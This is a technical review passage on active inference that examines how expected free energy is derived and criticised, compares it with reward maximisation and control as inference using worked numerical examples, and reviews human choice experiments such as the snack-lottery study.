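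The two options' scores differ at the second step. If the agent has read the cue, it knows where the prize is and can go there. It has nothing left to learn, so this step scores 0.14, and the total is 1.45 + 0.14 = 1.59. If the agent has entered an arm, it is equally likely to be stuck with the prize or the shock. The second step then scores 0.14 or 4.14, with an average of 2.14, and the total is 3.59. A softmax over −1.59 and −3.59 gives a probability of 0.88 to reading the cue and 0.12 to guessing. Halving the softmax temperature would raise the probability of reading the cue to 0.98.

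These figures treat guessing as one policy. If the modeller lists "go left" and "go right" separately, each has a total of 3.59, and the probability of choosing the cue falls to 0.79. The figures also assume that the agent makes the best second move after reading the cue. If it also chose that move by softmax, it would go to the prize with probability 0.87, stay at the cue with probability 0.12 and enter the wrong arm with probability 0.016. The total for the cue would then be 1.89, and the probability of choosing it would be 0.85 with guessing still counted as one policy.

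Even with the unreliable cue, the agent does better to read it first. The first step scores 1.95 and the second 0.44, because the agent enters the indicated arm with 80% confidence and finds out on arrival whether the cue was right. The total is 2.39, so the agent reads the cue first with probability 0.77 when the alternative is a single guess.

Over the whole episode, the agent learns exactly as much by guessing as by reading the cue. The 2-nat gap between the totals therefore comes entirely from the expected scores, which are 2 for reading the cue and 0 for guessing. The cue is valuable in this example because the agent learns where the prize is while it can still use the information.

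### When policies are fixed sequences

The calculation above lets the second move depend on what the agent saw. Many active inference models don't allow this, because their policies are fixed sequences of actions, each scored using the agent's current beliefs.

In the example, this removes the advantage of the cue. An agent committed to "cue, then left" expects the prize or the shock with equal probability at the second step, just as it would if it had entered an arm straight away. Scoring this sequence step by step gives 1.45 + 1.45 = 2.90. Entering an arm and staying there gets the same score, as does reading the cue twice. The usual method scores each step as if the agent had learned nothing in the steps before, so it counts the same information twice. Counting it once would raise all three totals equally, to 3.59.

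In van Oostrum and colleagues' T-maze, which has a similar layout, the cue is a slightly more probable first move than each arm. Of the fixed two-step sequences, visiting the cue twice has a probability of 0.091, visiting the cue and then an arm has 0.083, and choosing an arm both times has 0.075. Summed by first move, the probabilities are 0.30 for the cue and 0.27 for each arm. The arms are less probable because they give the expected result only 98% of the time, which adds 0.098 nats of ambiguity to each step spent there. The most probable sequence, reading the cue twice, never reaches a reward, but the agent avoids this by replanning. Once it has read the cue, the information gain falls to zero, and the arm with the reward becomes the most probable choice.

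Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, propose scoring policies recursively. For each action, the agent works out what it might observe, what it would then believe, and how good its next move would be given that belief. It averages over the possible observations and adds the result to the score of the first action. Friston and colleagues call an agent that plans this way sophisticated, because it has beliefs about its own future beliefs. Recursive scoring takes more computation than scoring fixed sequences of moves. With four actions there are already more than a million fixed sequences of ten moves, and a recursive search also branches on every possible observation. Friston and colleagues reduce the computation by ignoring paths that the agent considers very improbable.

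They introduce the idea with a task like the worked example, with two arms that pay or cost money and a third that shows which is which. They say the task is designed to confound agents that follow Bayesian decision theory, because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. This is true of fixed sequences, but an agent that can act on what the third arm shows can expect to earn more by going there first, even if it puts no value on information for its own sake.

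Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, tested how much worse an agent performs when it plans a fixed sequence of actions. In their Reactivity Maze, one of two locations gives the full reward of 1, a cue shows which, and a safe option pays 0.33. Leaving the cue puts the agent at a random location, so its next move has to depend on where it lands. The results over 200 episodes were as follows.

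| Planning method | Visited the cue | Got the full reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequences, scored by expected free energy | 66% | 61% |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 94% |
| Nuijten and colleagues' own method | 100% | 100% |

All three methods used expected free energy or an equivalent, so the differences between them come from how they represent the future. In a T-maze where every move had a deterministic result, all three visited the cue and found the reward in every episode. Replanning was enough in this maze because no safe option competed with the cue.

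### Must a free-energy minimiser use this score?

Variational free energy by itself is a poor guide to planning because it scores beliefs against observations, and future observations have not arrived. Parr and Friston show that the future then contributes only a complexity penalty. They call the resulting rule for choosing policies unsatisfying because it leaves out the agent's knowledge that observations will arrive. The standard remedy is to give the agent a prior belief that it will follow policies with low expected free energy.

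They defend this prior by reductio ad absurdum. Suppose a creature minimises free energy and acts out its prior beliefs about its own behaviour. If it did not expect to choose policies that minimise free energy, it would infer, and therefore pursue, policies that don't, which contradicts the assumption that it minimises free energy.

At most, this establishes that the agent should expect to minimise some kind of free energy in the future. It does not establish which kind. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, point out that there is more than one way to extend variational free energy to observations that have not arrived. They require a proper extension to have the two properties that make variational free energy useful. It should be a divergence between a posterior and a generative model, and it should be an upper bound on surprisal. They call the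 quantity that meets both requirements the free energy of the future. The two scores differ in one term:

Free energy of the future = E[ln q(s | o, π) − ln C(o, s)]

Expected free energy = E[ln q(s | π) − ln C(o, s)]

C(o, s) is a joint distribution that combines the goal with the agent's model. The free energy of the future uses the belief the agent would have after the observation, while expected free energy uses the belief it would have before. Expected free energy therefore equals the free energy of the future minus the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the drive to explore is built into the definition of expected free energy and does not follow from minimising free energy.

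Expected free energy also fails their second requirement. In the worked example, reading the cue has an expected surprisal of 2.14 under the goal distribution but an expected free energy of 1.45. Expected free energy is therefore not an upper bound on expected surprisal, and an agent can lower its expected free energy by learning more without lowering the surprisal.

Millidge and colleagues also argue that minimising the free energy of the future discourages exploration. Like variational free energy, it can be split into complexity and accuracy, and the complexity term is the information gain with a plus sign. An agent minimising it would try to get what it wants while changing its beliefs as little as possible. How far this holds depends on how C(o, s) is defined. If it is the goal over observations multiplied by the agent's own posterior, as in their derivation of expected free energy,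 the information gain cancels out. The free energy of the future is then 2.14 for reading the cue, for entering an arm and for waiting, so the agent is indifferent to information rather than averse to it. The objection holds under either definition, because it requires only that the agent is not rewarded for learning.

### Two alternative objectives

Millidge and colleagues offer a replacement that they call the free energy of the expected future. It is the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it wants, taken over states and observations together:

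KL[q(o, s | π) ‖ C(o, s)]

This objective includes the information gain and reduces to ordinary variational free energy once an observation has arrived, so the agent can use the same objective for perception and planning. The agent keeps an accurate model for making predictions and a temporary copy biased towards its goals, so those goals don't distort its beliefs about the world.

Its weakness is that it leaves out the ambiguity term of expected free energy and keeps only the risk. Millidge and colleagues describe this omission as a further incentive to explore, since it draws the agent towards states where it is unsure what it will observe. But observations in those states may be uninformative. Suppose the cue in the worked example showed left or right at random. The agent would still predict each reading with probability 0.5, so the first step would score 1.45, the same as for a perfect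 cue. Expected free energy adds an ambiguity of 0.69 and gives the random cue 2.14, the same as waiting. An agent that plans two steps ahead would still prefer the perfect cue, because only that cue improves the second step.

Parr and Friston published an alternative, generalised free energy, a year before this critique. It treats future observations as hidden variables, so the agent holds beliefs about them as it does about hidden states. The goal distribution becomes part of the generative model. Past time steps contribute ordinary variational free energy, while each future step contributes complexity, risk and ambiguity. Perception and policy choice then minimise the same quantity, and the agent doesn't need a special prior in favour of low expected free energy.

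Because the goal is part of its model, the agent becomes optimistic and considers future states more probable if they lead to preferred outcomes. Parr and Friston consider this realistic, since people would have no reason to shop for ingredients if they did not believe they would end up eating dinner. They compared expected and generalised free energy in a simulated T-maze where the arms were 90% reliable. Both agents went to the cue first and then to the correct arm. At the first step, however, the agent using expected free energy believed it would still be at the cue at the end of the episode, while the agent using generalised free energy believed it would be in one of the arms that might hold the reward.

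Generalised free energy does not fully answer the objection, because its information term still depends on a choice about how to write the objective. The method averages over the joint distribution of states and observations, but computes the entropy from the two separately. Parr and Friston state that the drive to seek information comes from this difference. If the agent treated states and observations as independent throughout, the method would become standard variational inference with missing data, and the drive would disappear.

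### Which forms can be unified

Champion and colleagues asked whether all the published forms of expected free energy follow from a single definition. Besides the two main forms, they considered two others. One replaces the risk over observations with a risk over states, which is the divergence between the predicted states and a goal distribution over states. The other combines an expected energy with the entropy of the predicted states, so a policy scores better if it keeps more states reachable.

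They found that the forms fall into two pairs. Risk over observations plus ambiguity equals the form with information gain, as shown above. Risk over states plus ambiguity equals the form with energy and entropy. The second pair is never lower than the first, provided the goal over observations is the one implied by the goal over states. All four are equal if every state produces its own unmistakable observation.

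Champion and colleagues leave open whether the gap between the pairs affects behaviour. A small calculation shows that it can. Their example world has two states, and the observation matches the state 60% of the time. If the agent wants to be in state 1 with probability 0.9, the implied goal over observations is 0.58 for the observation that matches state 1 and 0.42 for the other. One policy leads to state 1 for certain and another leads to state 2.

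| | Risk over observations plus ambiguity | Risk over states plus ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Policy leading to state 1 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Policy leading to state 2 | 0.74 | 2.98 |
| Softmax probability of the first policy | 0.52 | 0.90 |

The two states produce similar observations, so an agent that scores observations hardly distinguishes between the policies, while an agent that scores states strongly prefers one. Switching between the two kinds of scoring in a noisy environment may therefore give a modeller a very different agent.

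A 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston derives one form of the score, risk over states plus ambiguity, from the assumption that the agent will reach its preferred distribution of states. Champion and colleagues accept this justification, but it covers only the second pair of forms. They can recover all four forms, two of them only as upper bounds, by starting from risk over observations plus ambiguity, but they know of no rigorous justification for that starting point. The form with an explicit information gain therefore lacks such a derivation. Another derivation starts from the physics of the free energy principle and makes all four forms equal, but only for systems with almost no random fluctuations, where there is hardly any ambiguity to avoid.

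### Recasting the score as variational inference

*Active inference and artificial reasoning* still introduces planning by placing a prior over paths that favours low expected free energy. It supports this score on the grounds that it combines Bayesian decision theory, in which actions are chosen by their expected loss, with optimal experimental design, in which observations are chosen by the information they provide.

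Several recent papers try to do without the special score. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025), the first version of the paper that contains the Reactivity Maze, presented its result as restoring the alignment between planning and the free energy principle. The method adds three factors, called epistemic priors, to the generative model. One favours policies that keep many future states open, another favours states with predictable observations, and the third favours observations from which the agent would learn about unknown parameters of its model, such as which arm has the reward. The variational free energy of the enlarged model then equals the average expected free energy of the policies, plus a complexity term and a constant.

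In the T-maze experiment, agents with these priors found the reward in all 200 episodes. Agents without them never visited the cue and found the reward in about half of episodes. The priors made no difference in a larger grid world where the agent had to find a key and open a door. With a separate correction for planning over several steps, the agent succeeded in 89% of episodes with or without the priors. The key and door came into view as it moved, so it didn't need to make a detour for information.

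This is a genuine derivation, but it starts from priors that Nuijten and colleagues say they constructed to produce the desired result. Unusually, the priors also depend on the beliefs the agent is trying to compute, so the algorithm has to find beliefs consistent with the priors they generate. The result shows that an agent can plan with expected free energy by minimising variational free energy, but not that an agent minimising variational free energy must have these priors, which the reductio was meant to establish.

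*Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025) points out that expected free energy is defined over sequences of actions, so one cannot minimise it over beliefs. The paper rewrites the epistemic priors as entropy terms added to the ordinary variational free energy, which makes the additions easier to see. Different sets of terms give different kinds of inference, including active inference.

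*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) shows that planning with expected free energy needs both these terms and a further entropy term, taken from earlier work on planning. If an agent simply assumes that it will reach its goal and infers what must have happened, it will conclude that chance events turned out in its favour. The further term prevents this by making the agent choose actions that work without such luck.

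The combination was tested in three grid worlds, with 1,000 episodes per method. In RockSample, the agent can check whether a rock is good before collecting it, or leave for a fixed reward of 1. Agents using all the corrections retrieved 98.7% of the good rocks and earned 4.01 on average, while agents using the other methods all went straight to the exit. In Wumpus World, where the agent looks for gold among hidden dangers, the full method succeeded in 40.7% of episodes and the next best in 24.0%. In a frozen lake with noisy sensors, the full method succeeded in 95.9% of episodes, but an older method that values only clearer observations did equally well.

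These comparisons show that the information terms matter for this type of planner. The other methods let later moves depend on the agent's state, such as its location, but not on what it will have learned about the rocks. They assign no value to checking a rock because they do not account for how a good reading would lead the agent to collect it. A planner that models its own future beliefs, as in the worked example, could account for this benefit without an information term, but the experiments did not include such a planner.

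*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the construction to agents that are still learning several parts of their model. The objective is again ordinary variational free energy plus an entropy correction at each step. The method works only if the agent's approximate beliefs preserve the dependence between what it will observe and what it does not know. The mean-field approximation, which makes large models manageable, can remove this dependence. The information gains are then zero, so the agent has no incentive to explore.

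## How does this differ from maximising reward?

Reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. Many of its methods estimate a value function, which gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. In 2009 Friston and colleagues argued that an account of behaviour needs neither reward nor value functions, since their mountain-car agent behaved much like agents trained on reward. They suggested that explaining adaptive behaviour through expected reward "may represent a slight misdirection".

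One complaint about explaining behaviour by reward is that the explanation can be circular. Sajid and colleagues give the example of someone who goes to a café because coffee is rewarding, when the evidence that coffee is rewarding is that the person goes to the café. Active inference is also meant to be simpler. *What is value* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) replaces cost functions with prior beliefs, so that an agent can act by minimising the same free energy that it minimises in perception.

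Critics reply that taking the logarithm of a goal distribution gives a reward function, and people who work within the theory agree. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, define the utility of an outcome as the logarithm of its goal probability, so a plan's expected utility is the expected log-probability of its outcomes. The complaint about coffee also applies to goal distributions if the only evidence that coffee has a high goal probability is that people go and get it. Some early simulations also used cost functions. The mountain-car agent in Friston and Ao's (2012) *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* finds its goal almost immediately without ever learning a value function, but the modellers supply it with a cost function.

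*Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes active inference as needing no explicit reward function, although its model includes a distribution over preferred observations. Restating reward maximisation in the terms of active inference, or the reverse, doesn't settle much, since under suitable conditions one can redescribe any admissible decision rule as Bayesian. A more useful question is whether active inference agents and reward-maximising agents ever choose differently.

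### Matching a distribution and maximising a sum

Suppose an agent observes outcomes exactly, and its goal distribution gives outcome A a probability of 0.8 and outcome B a probability of 0.2. The agent can choose A for certain, or take a gamble that yields A 80% of the time and B otherwise. The gamble's predicted outcomes match the goal distribution, so their KL divergence from it is 0. Choosing A for certain gives a divergence of ln(1/0.8), or about 0.223. An agent that minimises the divergence therefore takes the gamble.

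Now give a reward maximiser the same preferences as rewards, −0.223 for A and −1.609 for B. A certain A is worth −0.223 and the gamble is worth −0.500 on average, so this agent takes the certain A. The reason for the disagreement is visible when the divergence is written as

KL[q ‖ C] = −E[ln C(o)] − H[q(o)]

The first term is the negative expected reward. The second subtracts the entropy of the predicted outcomes, so a plan scores better if its outcome is harder to predict. The gamble's expected reward is lower by 0.277, but its entropy is 0.500.

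No reward function over A and B can reproduce this choice. The expected reward of a gamble is an average of the rewards for its outcomes, so it cannot exceed both of them. But the matching agent prefers the gamble both to getting A for certain and to getting B for certain, which has a divergence of 1.609. The critics are right that a goal distribution contains the same information as a reward function, but an agent that matches the distribution uses it differently. One could call the negative divergence a reward, but it would depend on the agent's predictions as well as on what happened, and the reward hypothesis concerns a signal that the agent receives.

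Lowering the temperature of the goal distribution makes the agents behave more alike. With an 80/20 goal at T = 1, the scores of A and B differ by ln 4, or 1.39. In the table, this difference stays fixed and only the temperature changes.

| Temperature | Goal probability of A | Divergence of a certain A | Divergence of the 80/20 gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.405 | 0.044 | Gamble |
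| 1 | 0.800 | 0.223 | 0 | Gamble |
| 0.5 | 0.941 | 0.061 | 0.115 | Certain A |
| 0.25 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.613 | Certain A |

The choice switches at a temperature of about 0.55. Below that, the agent can still differ from a reward maximiser. At T = 0.5, for example, it would prefer a gamble with a 94% chance of A to a certain A. The difference disappears only as the temperature approaches zero.

The table also shows that the agents respond differently to the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward never changes what a reward maximiser does, but for the matching agent it is equivalent to lowering T from 1 to 0.5, which reverses the choice.

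If every available action has a certain outcome, all the entropies are zero and the two agents rank the actions identically. The agent then need not match the preferred probabilities, although Sajid and colleagues describe its aim as spending time in states in proportion to them. If it plans five certain outcomes in a row, with the 80/20 goal at each step, five As have a total divergence of 1.12, while four As and a B have 2.50, so the best plan is to have A every time. The agent would obtain A 80% of the time only if it picked its plan at random, for instance by a softmax over the 32 possible sequences.

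The preference for the gamble also depends on how the modeller describes it. So far the gamble has led to one of two states, each of which the agent recognises on arrival. The modeller could instead say that it leads to a single state that produces observation A 80% of the time. The probabilities of A and B are the same, so a reward maximiser would value the gamble the same under both descriptions. But expected free energy now includes an ambiguity of 0.500, which makes the gamble worse than the certain A at 0.223. Gottwald and Braun (2020) point out in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* that preferences can reverse in this way even when the predicted outcomes stay the same.

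### When an active inference agent maximises reward

In their paper on reward maximisation, Da Costa and colleagues proved that the two approaches lead to the same actions under certain conditions. They assume a finite number of steps, a known reward for each state and known probabilities of moving between states, so the agent has nothing to learn about how the world works. Their standard for maximising reward is Bellman optimality. A rule that assigns an action to every state at every time is Bellman optimal if no other rule has a higher expected future reward from any state at any time.

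One can construct such a rule by backward induction, which Ernst Zermelo developed in 1913 to study chess. It starts with the last decision and works out the best action in every possible situation. It then does the same for the second-to-last decision, assuming the last action will be the best available, and continues back to the present.

Da Costa and colleagues give the agent a goal distribution built from the rewards and let its temperature fall towards zero. With fully observed states, expected free energy is just the risk, and multiplying it by T gives

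T × G = −(expected reward) − T × (entropy of future states) + a term that is the same for every plan

As T falls, the entropy counts for less. In the limit it only breaks ties between plans with equal expected reward, and the agent picks the one that leaves more future states open. This result describes the agent's choices as T approaches zero. At exactly zero, every plan with any chance of missing the best outcome would have infinite risk, and the agent could not compare such plans. If there are finitely many plans, some positive temperature is low enough for the agent to choose one that maximises reward, as 0.55 was in the example.

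This covers the choice between fixed sequences of actions, but Bellman optimality also requires the agent to plan how it will respond to what happens. Even when an agent can see every state, fixed sequences can fail as they did in the Reactivity Maze, because the best next move may depend on where the agent has ended up by chance.

The standard scheme scores fixed sequences of actions, so it is guaranteed to be Bellman optimal only when it plans a single step ahead. Da Costa and colleagues show that sophisticated inference, the recursive method, coincides with backward induction in the low-temperature limit and is optimal over any finite number of steps. The shortfall comes from scoring fixed sequences rather than from free energy itself, since a reward maximiser that compared fixed sequences would make the same mistake.

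The results carry over to partially observed problems if the agent's beliefs are exact posteriors. The agent then uses ambiguity as well as entropy to choose among plans with the same expected reward, preferring those that leave a wide range of future states possible and make those states easy to identify from observations. The published algorithm for sophisticated inference generally approximates its beliefs, so how close it comes to the maximum reward depends on how good the approximation is.

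Under the theorem, reward maximisation is a special case of active inference. It arises only if the modeller chooses a goal distribution so sharp that the agent loses its preference for gambles and any interest in information that does not increase the expected reward. The theorem gives no reason to think that an agent with an ordinary, spread-out goal maximises reward.

### Two quantities called free energy

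Some models of decision-making minimise or maximise a "free energy" but keep reward at their centre. Gottwald and Braun separate this quantity, which they call free energy from constraints, from the variational free energy of active inference. It is a trade-off between utility and the cost of deliberation:

F = E[U] − (1/β) KL[p ‖ p₀]

Here p₀ gives the probabilities of the agent choosing each option without thinking, p gives the probabilities after it has thought, and a larger β means a smaller penalty for thinking. The agent tries to maximise F.

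Suppose two options are worth 2 and 0, and that without deliberation the agent would choose either with equal probability. At β = 1, always choosing the better option has a utility of 2 and a processing penalty of 0.69, which leaves 1.31. Choosing it 88% of the time has an expected utility of 1.76 and a penalty of 0.33, which leaves 1.43, the highest value possible. The agent sometimes chooses the worse option because never doing so would raise the penalty by more than it would raise the expected utility. In this account, β reflects how much processing the agent can do.

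Variational free energy involves no such trade-off. Gottwald and Braun describe it as a measure of how badly a trial distribution fits some positive function φ, much as squared error measures how badly one number fits another. It is lowest when the trial distribution equals φ divided by its total, so minimising it can replace applying Bayes' rule. Setting φ = exp(−βE), where E is an energy, turns one kind of free energy into the other, apart from a change of sign if one starts with utility. But this substitution does not explain why there should be an energy or what determines β.

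A penalty on deliberation makes the agent's choices more random, whereas the entropy term in the risk favours outcomes that are spread out. An agent with a deliberation penalty and no prior leaning towards either option would sometimes take the 80/20 gamble by mistake, but at every β it would choose the certain A more often.

Finding the best trade-off between utility and deliberation may be harder than the original decision, and deliberating about that trade-off would take further effort, and so on without end. Gottwald and Braun suggest avoiding this regress by using the trade-off to describe the agent's behaviour, without requiring the agent to compute it.

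Active inference has to combine the agent's goals and its model of the world in a single function φ, and Bayesian inference does not determine how. When modellers use expected free energy to do this, φ depends on the same beliefs that the agent is fitting to it. Most algorithms avoid this circularity by updating beliefs about states under one free energy and choosing plans under another. Perception and action then no longer minimise the same quantity, which weakens the argument for active inference based on its simplicity.

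### Inferring the actions that lead to success

Reward maximisers can also use inference to choose actions. In control as inference, a family of methods from machine learning, the model contains an extra yes-or-no variable for success, and the probability of success is the exponential of the reward. The agent assumes it will succeed and infers which actions would lead to success.

*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge et al., 2020) finds that the two frameworks differ mainly in where the goal enters the model. Control as inference leaves the agent's predictions about the world unchanged and puts the goal in the likelihood of an added variable that represents success. Active inference changes the prior over observations, so that the model predicts the observations the agent wants. By Bayes' rule, placing the goal in the prior produces an information gain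 term that is absent when the goal is in the likelihood. An active inference agent therefore seeks out informative observations, while the standard form of control as inference explores only by making its actions more random.

Their comparison includes an ambiguity term in control as inference that active inference lacks, whereas Da Costa and colleagues write that active inference minimises ambiguity and control as inference does not. The papers conflict less than they seem to, because ambiguity lowers the information gain, so an active inference agent avoids it even when its objective has no separate term for it. Control as inference usually assumes that the agent can see the state, which leaves no ambiguity to avoid.

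Several formal results show that active inference and control as inference are closely related. Gottwald and Braun show that if modellers multiply the goal distribution directly into the generative model, the result is a special case of control as inference in which ln C is the reward. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* uses a model of this form and so classes active inference as a kind of control as inference. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives a formulation equivalent to active inference from optimal control with partial observations. According to Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), control as inference is in effect active inference with the free energy of the future as its objective.

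Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, which is closely related to active inference, adds the entropy of the agent's actions, multiplied by a weight the designer chooses, to the reward. Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm of this type, learned from fewer samples than methods that maximise reward alone. Similarly, in Sweeney and colleagues' formulation of active inference, the agent minimises its expected free energy plus a penalty for departing from its habits. This penalty is a KL divergence, like the one developers use to keep a language model close to an earlier version during training. If the agent has no habits, the penalty is a constant minus the entropy of its actions. Both theories then use the same softmax over plans, and only the score differs.

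Applying each method to the choice between getting A for certain and taking the 80/20 gamble shows the remaining difference. The rewards are again ln 0.8 and ln 0.2, action entropy has a weight of 1, and the agent has no prior leaning towards either option.

| Method | Probability of taking the certain A | Probability of taking the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | 1 | 0 |
| Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 0.43 |
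| Control as inference, with exact conditioning on success | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Active inference, with a softmax over the risk | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Exact conditioning makes the gamble slightly more attractive than entropy regularisation does because it lets the agent assume it will be lucky. Given that it has succeeded, the agent believes with probability 0.94 that the gamble gave it A. Millidge and colleagues note that practical versions prevent this by fixing the agent's beliefs about how the world responds to its actions. In this example, that gives the same figures as entropy regularisation.

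Only active inference makes the gamble the more probable choice. If one option guaranteed A and the other guaranteed B, the last three methods would all give choice probabilities of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

### Is curiosity built in or added?

A reward maximiser that accounts for its own uncertainty when planning, as in Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, seeks information because knowing more will let it get more reward. In the maze with the cue, the expected scores alone were enough to make reading the cue the better first move. Introductions to active inference often say that reward maximisation has no mechanism for exploration, so designers have to add one. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, a 2025 review, makes this contrast and gives the example of an agent that occasionally acts at random. The contrast fits agents that learn the values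 of actions by trial and error, but it fits less well for agents that plan with their uncertainty taken into account.

Unlike a reward maximiser, an active inference agent will give up reward even for information it cannot use. When its goal is over observations, multiplying expected free energy by T makes the information term equal to T times the information gain, so each nat is worth T points of reward. The agent would give up as much as 0.69 points at T = 1, or 0.07 points at T = 0.1, to learn the answer to a fifty-fifty question that had no bearing on anything it could do.

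Supporters of active inference claim that it has an advantage over methods that need an extra parameter to weigh curiosity against reward. Sajid and colleagues draw this contrast, though they grant that the precision of the agent's priors plays an analogous role. The temperature of the goal distribution is such a parameter, so a modeller who sharpens the goal to make the agent more determined also makes it less curious.

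The curiosity in active inference can also be replaced. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) separated a 2015 version of active inference into an inference method, an action-selection method and an objective. They found that the objective could be any function that scores a sequence of actions using the agent's beliefs about its consequences. One alternative is empowerment, which favours situations where the agent's actions strongly influence what it will later sense. Another is predictive information, which favours experience that is varied but lets the agent predict what comes next.

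A third alternative, knowledge seeking, rewards the agent for learning the parameters of its model. Biehl and colleagues point out that some versions of expected free energy already contain this term, called novelty. Their formal argument shows that an agent can infer and select its actions as the theory describes while pursuing an objective other than minimising expected free energy. They leave the question of which objective produces the most lifelike behaviour to later work.

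When Sajid and colleagues removed the reward signal from their frozen lake simulation, the active inference agent still sought information, but an agent using Q-learning, which learns the value of each action by trial and error, did not. However, a reinforcement learning agent with a Bayesian model of the lake behaved much like the active inference agent. It used Thompson sampling, drawing one possible world from its beliefs and acting as if that world were real. This also suggests that the contrast with Q-learning comes more from having a model and tracking uncertainty than from minimising free energy.

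### Which differences are only notation

Calling ln C a utility, or calling a reward a log-preference, does not change what an agent does. Treating the reward signal as one more observation does not change it either, and Torresan and colleagues show that this can be done without altering the structure of the decision process. When every action has a known and certain outcome, a goal distribution and a reward function differ only in notation.

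The theories make different predictions when options differ in how predictable or informative their outcomes are. At a positive temperature, an active inference agent with fully observed outcomes may turn down a certain best outcome for a gamble, and one with hidden states to learn about may give up reward for information that doesn't help it earn more. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor can also change an active inference agent's choices. An experiment that only records whether people find the larger reward cannot detect these effects, and an agent with a sharp enough goal would not show them. To distinguish the theories, an experimenter has to offer options with similar expected rewards but different uncertainty, and estimate the temperature from other choices so that it cannot be adjusted afterwards to fit the result.

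## Do people choose the way the theory says?

Active inference makes several testable predictions about human choices. People should give up some reward for information, even if they can't use it to earn more. When two options are equally attractive, they should prefer the one with the wider range of possible outcomes. They should also choose more consistently when they are more confident in their plans, and a researcher should be able to estimate that confidence from their choices.

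Active inference shares some of these claims with other theories. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, set out to separate its distinctive predictions from those that also follow from Bayesian inference, predictive coding or active learning. The review *Prediction in action* lists two predictions as unique to active inference. People should maximise information gain when options have equal utility, and the randomness of their exploration should depend on the precision of their beliefs about policies. But a reward maximiser with a bonus for uncertain options would also seek information when the rewards are equal, and every model with a softmax has a temperature that controls randomness. The more distinctive claim is that people infer how confident to be from their situation, so their confidence changes during the task.

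Supporters of the theory have also proposed where the brain carries out these calculations. In *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization*, Hartwig and Peters (2021) place the goal distribution in the orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and predictions of each policy's outcomes in the pre-supplementary motor area. They suggest that the anterior cingulate cortex compares the two to work out the risk. Other researchers interpret anterior cingulate activity as selecting actions or detecting conflict between them, so this activity does not by itself support active inference over these other accounts.

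Dopamine is the signal most often proposed for confidence in policies. The 2020 brain-imaging study mentioned earlier related variability in people's choices to dopamine receptors in the striatum, as one would expect if dopamine plays this role. But a reinforcement learning model can describe the same variability with its own temperature parameter.

### The snack lotteries

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, tested whether people prefer a wider range of outcomes. They recruited 20 students in Salzburg and asked them not to eat for at least three and a half hours beforehand. Each student rated 18 snacks, and the researchers kept the six in the middle of the ranking so that nobody was playing for a favourite or a snack they disliked.

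In each of 300 trials, the student chose between two lotteries, each containing one to four different snacks. Each lottery paid out one of its snacks, all equally likely. At the end, the researchers picked one of the student's choices at random and played that lottery for a real snack. In half of the trials, the two lotteries had similar average ratings but different numbers of snacks. Someone who cared only about expected utility would choose almost at random in these trials. An agent that matches a goal distribution would lean towards the lottery with more snacks, because its outcome has more entropy (zero for one snack, 0.69 for two and 1.39 for four).

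The researchers first ran a regression to estimate how strongly three factors influenced the students' choices. The factors were the differences between the two lotteries in expected utility, in the variance of the ratings (risk in the economic sense) and in entropy. On average, higher expected utility and higher entropy each made the students more likely to choose a lottery. Individually, fourteen students significantly preferred higher entropy, three significantly avoided it, and three showed no clear effect.

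The researchers then compared a model containing expected utility and economic risk with one that also contained entropy. The larger model did better, with an exceedance probability of 0.99, or 0.92 when they used only the trials with similar expected utilities. This is the probability that a model describes more people in the population than its rivals do, not the share of choices it predicted. A weakness of the comparison is that the regression lets the effect of entropy go in either direction, so the 16 students for whom adding entropy improved the model's score include the three who avoided variety.

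A further analysis avoided this problem. Schwartenbeck and colleagues built an active inference model of the task, in which entropy can only make a lottery more attractive, and compared it with a version without the entropy term. The full model scored better for 15 of the 20 students. One student accounts for about two thirds of its total advantage, although the researchers used a group method that limits the influence of outliers. The model's estimates of the students' preferences, based on their choices, also had a correlation of 0.90 with the students' ratings.

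The models included a precision parameter, which represents confidence, for each student. Estimating it separately for each person improved the fit considerably. When the researchers gave everyone the same value, the total scores of the two models were almost equal. The improved fit supports the claim that people differ in confidence, but seven of the 20 estimates were at the upper or lower limit the researchers had set, so the measurement was rough. Each trial was a single choice with nothing to learn, so confidence could not change during a trial, and the experiment did not test whether people adjust it to the situation.

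Schwartenbeck and colleagues then examined the trials where the two models disagreed most, those in which active inference gave one lottery at least a 70% chance of being chosen and expected utility gave it at most 55%. The 18 students who had such trials chose the lottery favoured by active inference 75% of the time; the other two students had none. This is weaker evidence than predicting new choices would be, because the researchers had estimated both models' parameters from the students' choices in the same task.

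In a control experiment, 19 other people chose between sets of one to four colours. After each choice, a square in one of the chosen colours appeared on the screen for four seconds. The participants won nothing, and the researchers had left out colours that the participants strongly liked or disliked. People still tended to choose the set with more colours, even after the researchers accounted for their colour preferences.

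### Does the theory predict a preference for variety?

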